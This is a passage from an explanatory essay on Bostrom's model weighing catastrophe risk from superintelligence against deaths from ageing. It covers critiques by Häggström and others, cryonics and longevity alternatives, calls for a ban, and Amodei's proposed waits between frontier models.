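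The calculations also assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the benefits. If only a tenth of people received the treatments and the rest kept their 40 years, the 97 per cent limit would fall to 77 per cent. It would fall to 25 per cent if only one person in a hundred received them. Bostrom leaves out the question of who gains from AGI, except for differences that result from its timing.

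Another reader found a more disturbing consequence in a footnote that lets x stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simple model then rates a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as equal to killing exactly 97 per cent of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call the second plan monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have children. Bostrom answered that choosing people to kill may be morally different from letting technology develop, and that many people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both answers are reasonable, but they rely on moral principles that the model leaves out.

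Some readers worried about results worse than extinction, such as a small group using AI to control everyone else permanently. The worst outcome in the model is death, so it can't represent a life that people would rather not have.

Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. A patient who chooses risky surgery risks only their own life, but a company that launches superintelligence risks everyone's. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied to a similar criticism that his analysis could inform the decision whoever ought to make it, and that the real decision will probably not come from a fully legitimate process. This defends doing the calculation, but it doesn't answer Häggström's point that nobody has the right to act on it for everyone else.

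### Could ageing end without superintelligence?

A treatment for ageing that didn't require superintelligence would remove much of the reason to hurry. Bostrom gives an example in which people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 per cent within five years. During a 50-year delay, people would then die at today's rate for five years and at about a tenth of that rate for the other 45, so fewer would die than in ten years at today's rate. Humanity could use the 50 years to make AI much safer.

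He also tests the case where the yearly risk of death drops to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI is available. The best pause gets longer, but not dramatically, mainly because people are still impatient, with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and safety progress soon slows. With a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, the best pause is sometimes much longer.

However, Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the pace of safety research in great detail. Several readers saw this as the paper's main gap. In the tables where launching soon comes out best, he assumes that almost nobody will escape ageing by other means. Bostrom replied that longevity medicine has made slow progress so far but that AI short of general intelligence might speed it up. The evidence supports his first point, since gains in life expectancy remain far below escape velocity. The second is a reason to fund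 narrow AI for biology, which could save lives without the danger of a superintelligence. It would also help if superintelligence proved impossible or came very late.

Readers also brought up cryonics. If doctors could preserve people well enough to revive them later, death during a delay might not be final, and humanity would have less reason to hurry. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics would justify a later launch. He thought there was some chance that present methods already preserve enough of the brain, but noted that hardly anyone signs up. A person frozen today would also lose their place in society and wake among strangers, if they woke at all. With so few people enrolled, cryonics does little to change how much a delay would harm humanity.

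### Bans, waits and acceleration

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that they propose no end date, although they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, perhaps after genetic engineering has produced people clever enough to do it safely. Their argument is based on the risk of extinction, but it doesn't require them to ignore deaths from ageing. If the risk is 99 per cent, launching now gives the average person 14 expected years of life instead of 40, so even someone who cares only about people alive today should oppose it. Their dispute with Bostrom is therefore partly about how high the risk is and how quickly anyone can reduce it.

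Bostrom's objections to a long ban are mostly practical. Governments might exempt military projects or drive the work to less cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the ban, making later progress sudden and more dangerous. A temporary measure might also become permanent, since whoever holds power on the planned launch date could always prefer to wait a little longer. He lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong and only a few possible benefits of calling for one, such as more money for safety research. He gives no probabilities for any of them, so the length of the list is weak evidence of whether a ban would do more harm than good.

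Among supporters of faster AI development, Goertzel argues most directly from deaths by ageing. Marc Andreessen makes a broader argument, writing in a 2023 manifesto that slowing AI would lead to preventable deaths, including from car crashes and pandemics. Such arguments don't depend on a cure for ageing, but without one the possible gain in life expectancy is much smaller, and so is the risk it could justify. Many other supporters of rapid development appeal mainly to economic growth or competition with China, and Bostrom's calculations have little bearing on either.

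Dario Amodei agrees in part with both camps. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls starting out as a biologist and moving to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for major diseases. He argues that the chance of disaster depends on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, and so isn't fixed. Bostrom's models allow the risk to fall but take the speed at which it falls as given, whereas Amodei sees that speed as the main thing policy can change.

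The essay, published on 30 November, proposes a law that would make companies at the frontier of AI wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. The purpose is to slow the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. Amodei mentions cures as a benefit of AI, but he justifies the waits on safety grounds and doesn't weigh them against deaths from ageing.

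About 15 million people die every 90 days, but a 90-day delay would cause that many deaths only if the finished technology prevented every death and arrived a full 90 days later because of the delay. In Bostrom's model, when the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent, a 90-day delay is worthwhile if it lowers that risk by about half a percentage point. With realistic death rates, less than a fifth of a point is enough. Outside testers could easily achieve that by finding one serious fault, but a delay that nobody used for testing would achieve nothing. Each new generation of models could also bring another delay, and these would add up.

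Häggström criticised Amodei as well as Bostrom, because Amodei described the dangers vividly but still insisted on pressing ahead. He wrote before Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, so the criticism about pressing ahead is now out of date. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call. The legislative plan has had less support, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

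Amodei's waits and Bostrom's pause are more similar than their timing suggests. Bostrom warns that pausing too early could make people unwilling to pause again when it matters. But each of Amodei's waits would begin when a company had a finished model to examine, which is when Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive. The waits would come before every major step instead of once at the end, so they would offer some protection if developers failed to recognise the last safe moment to stop.
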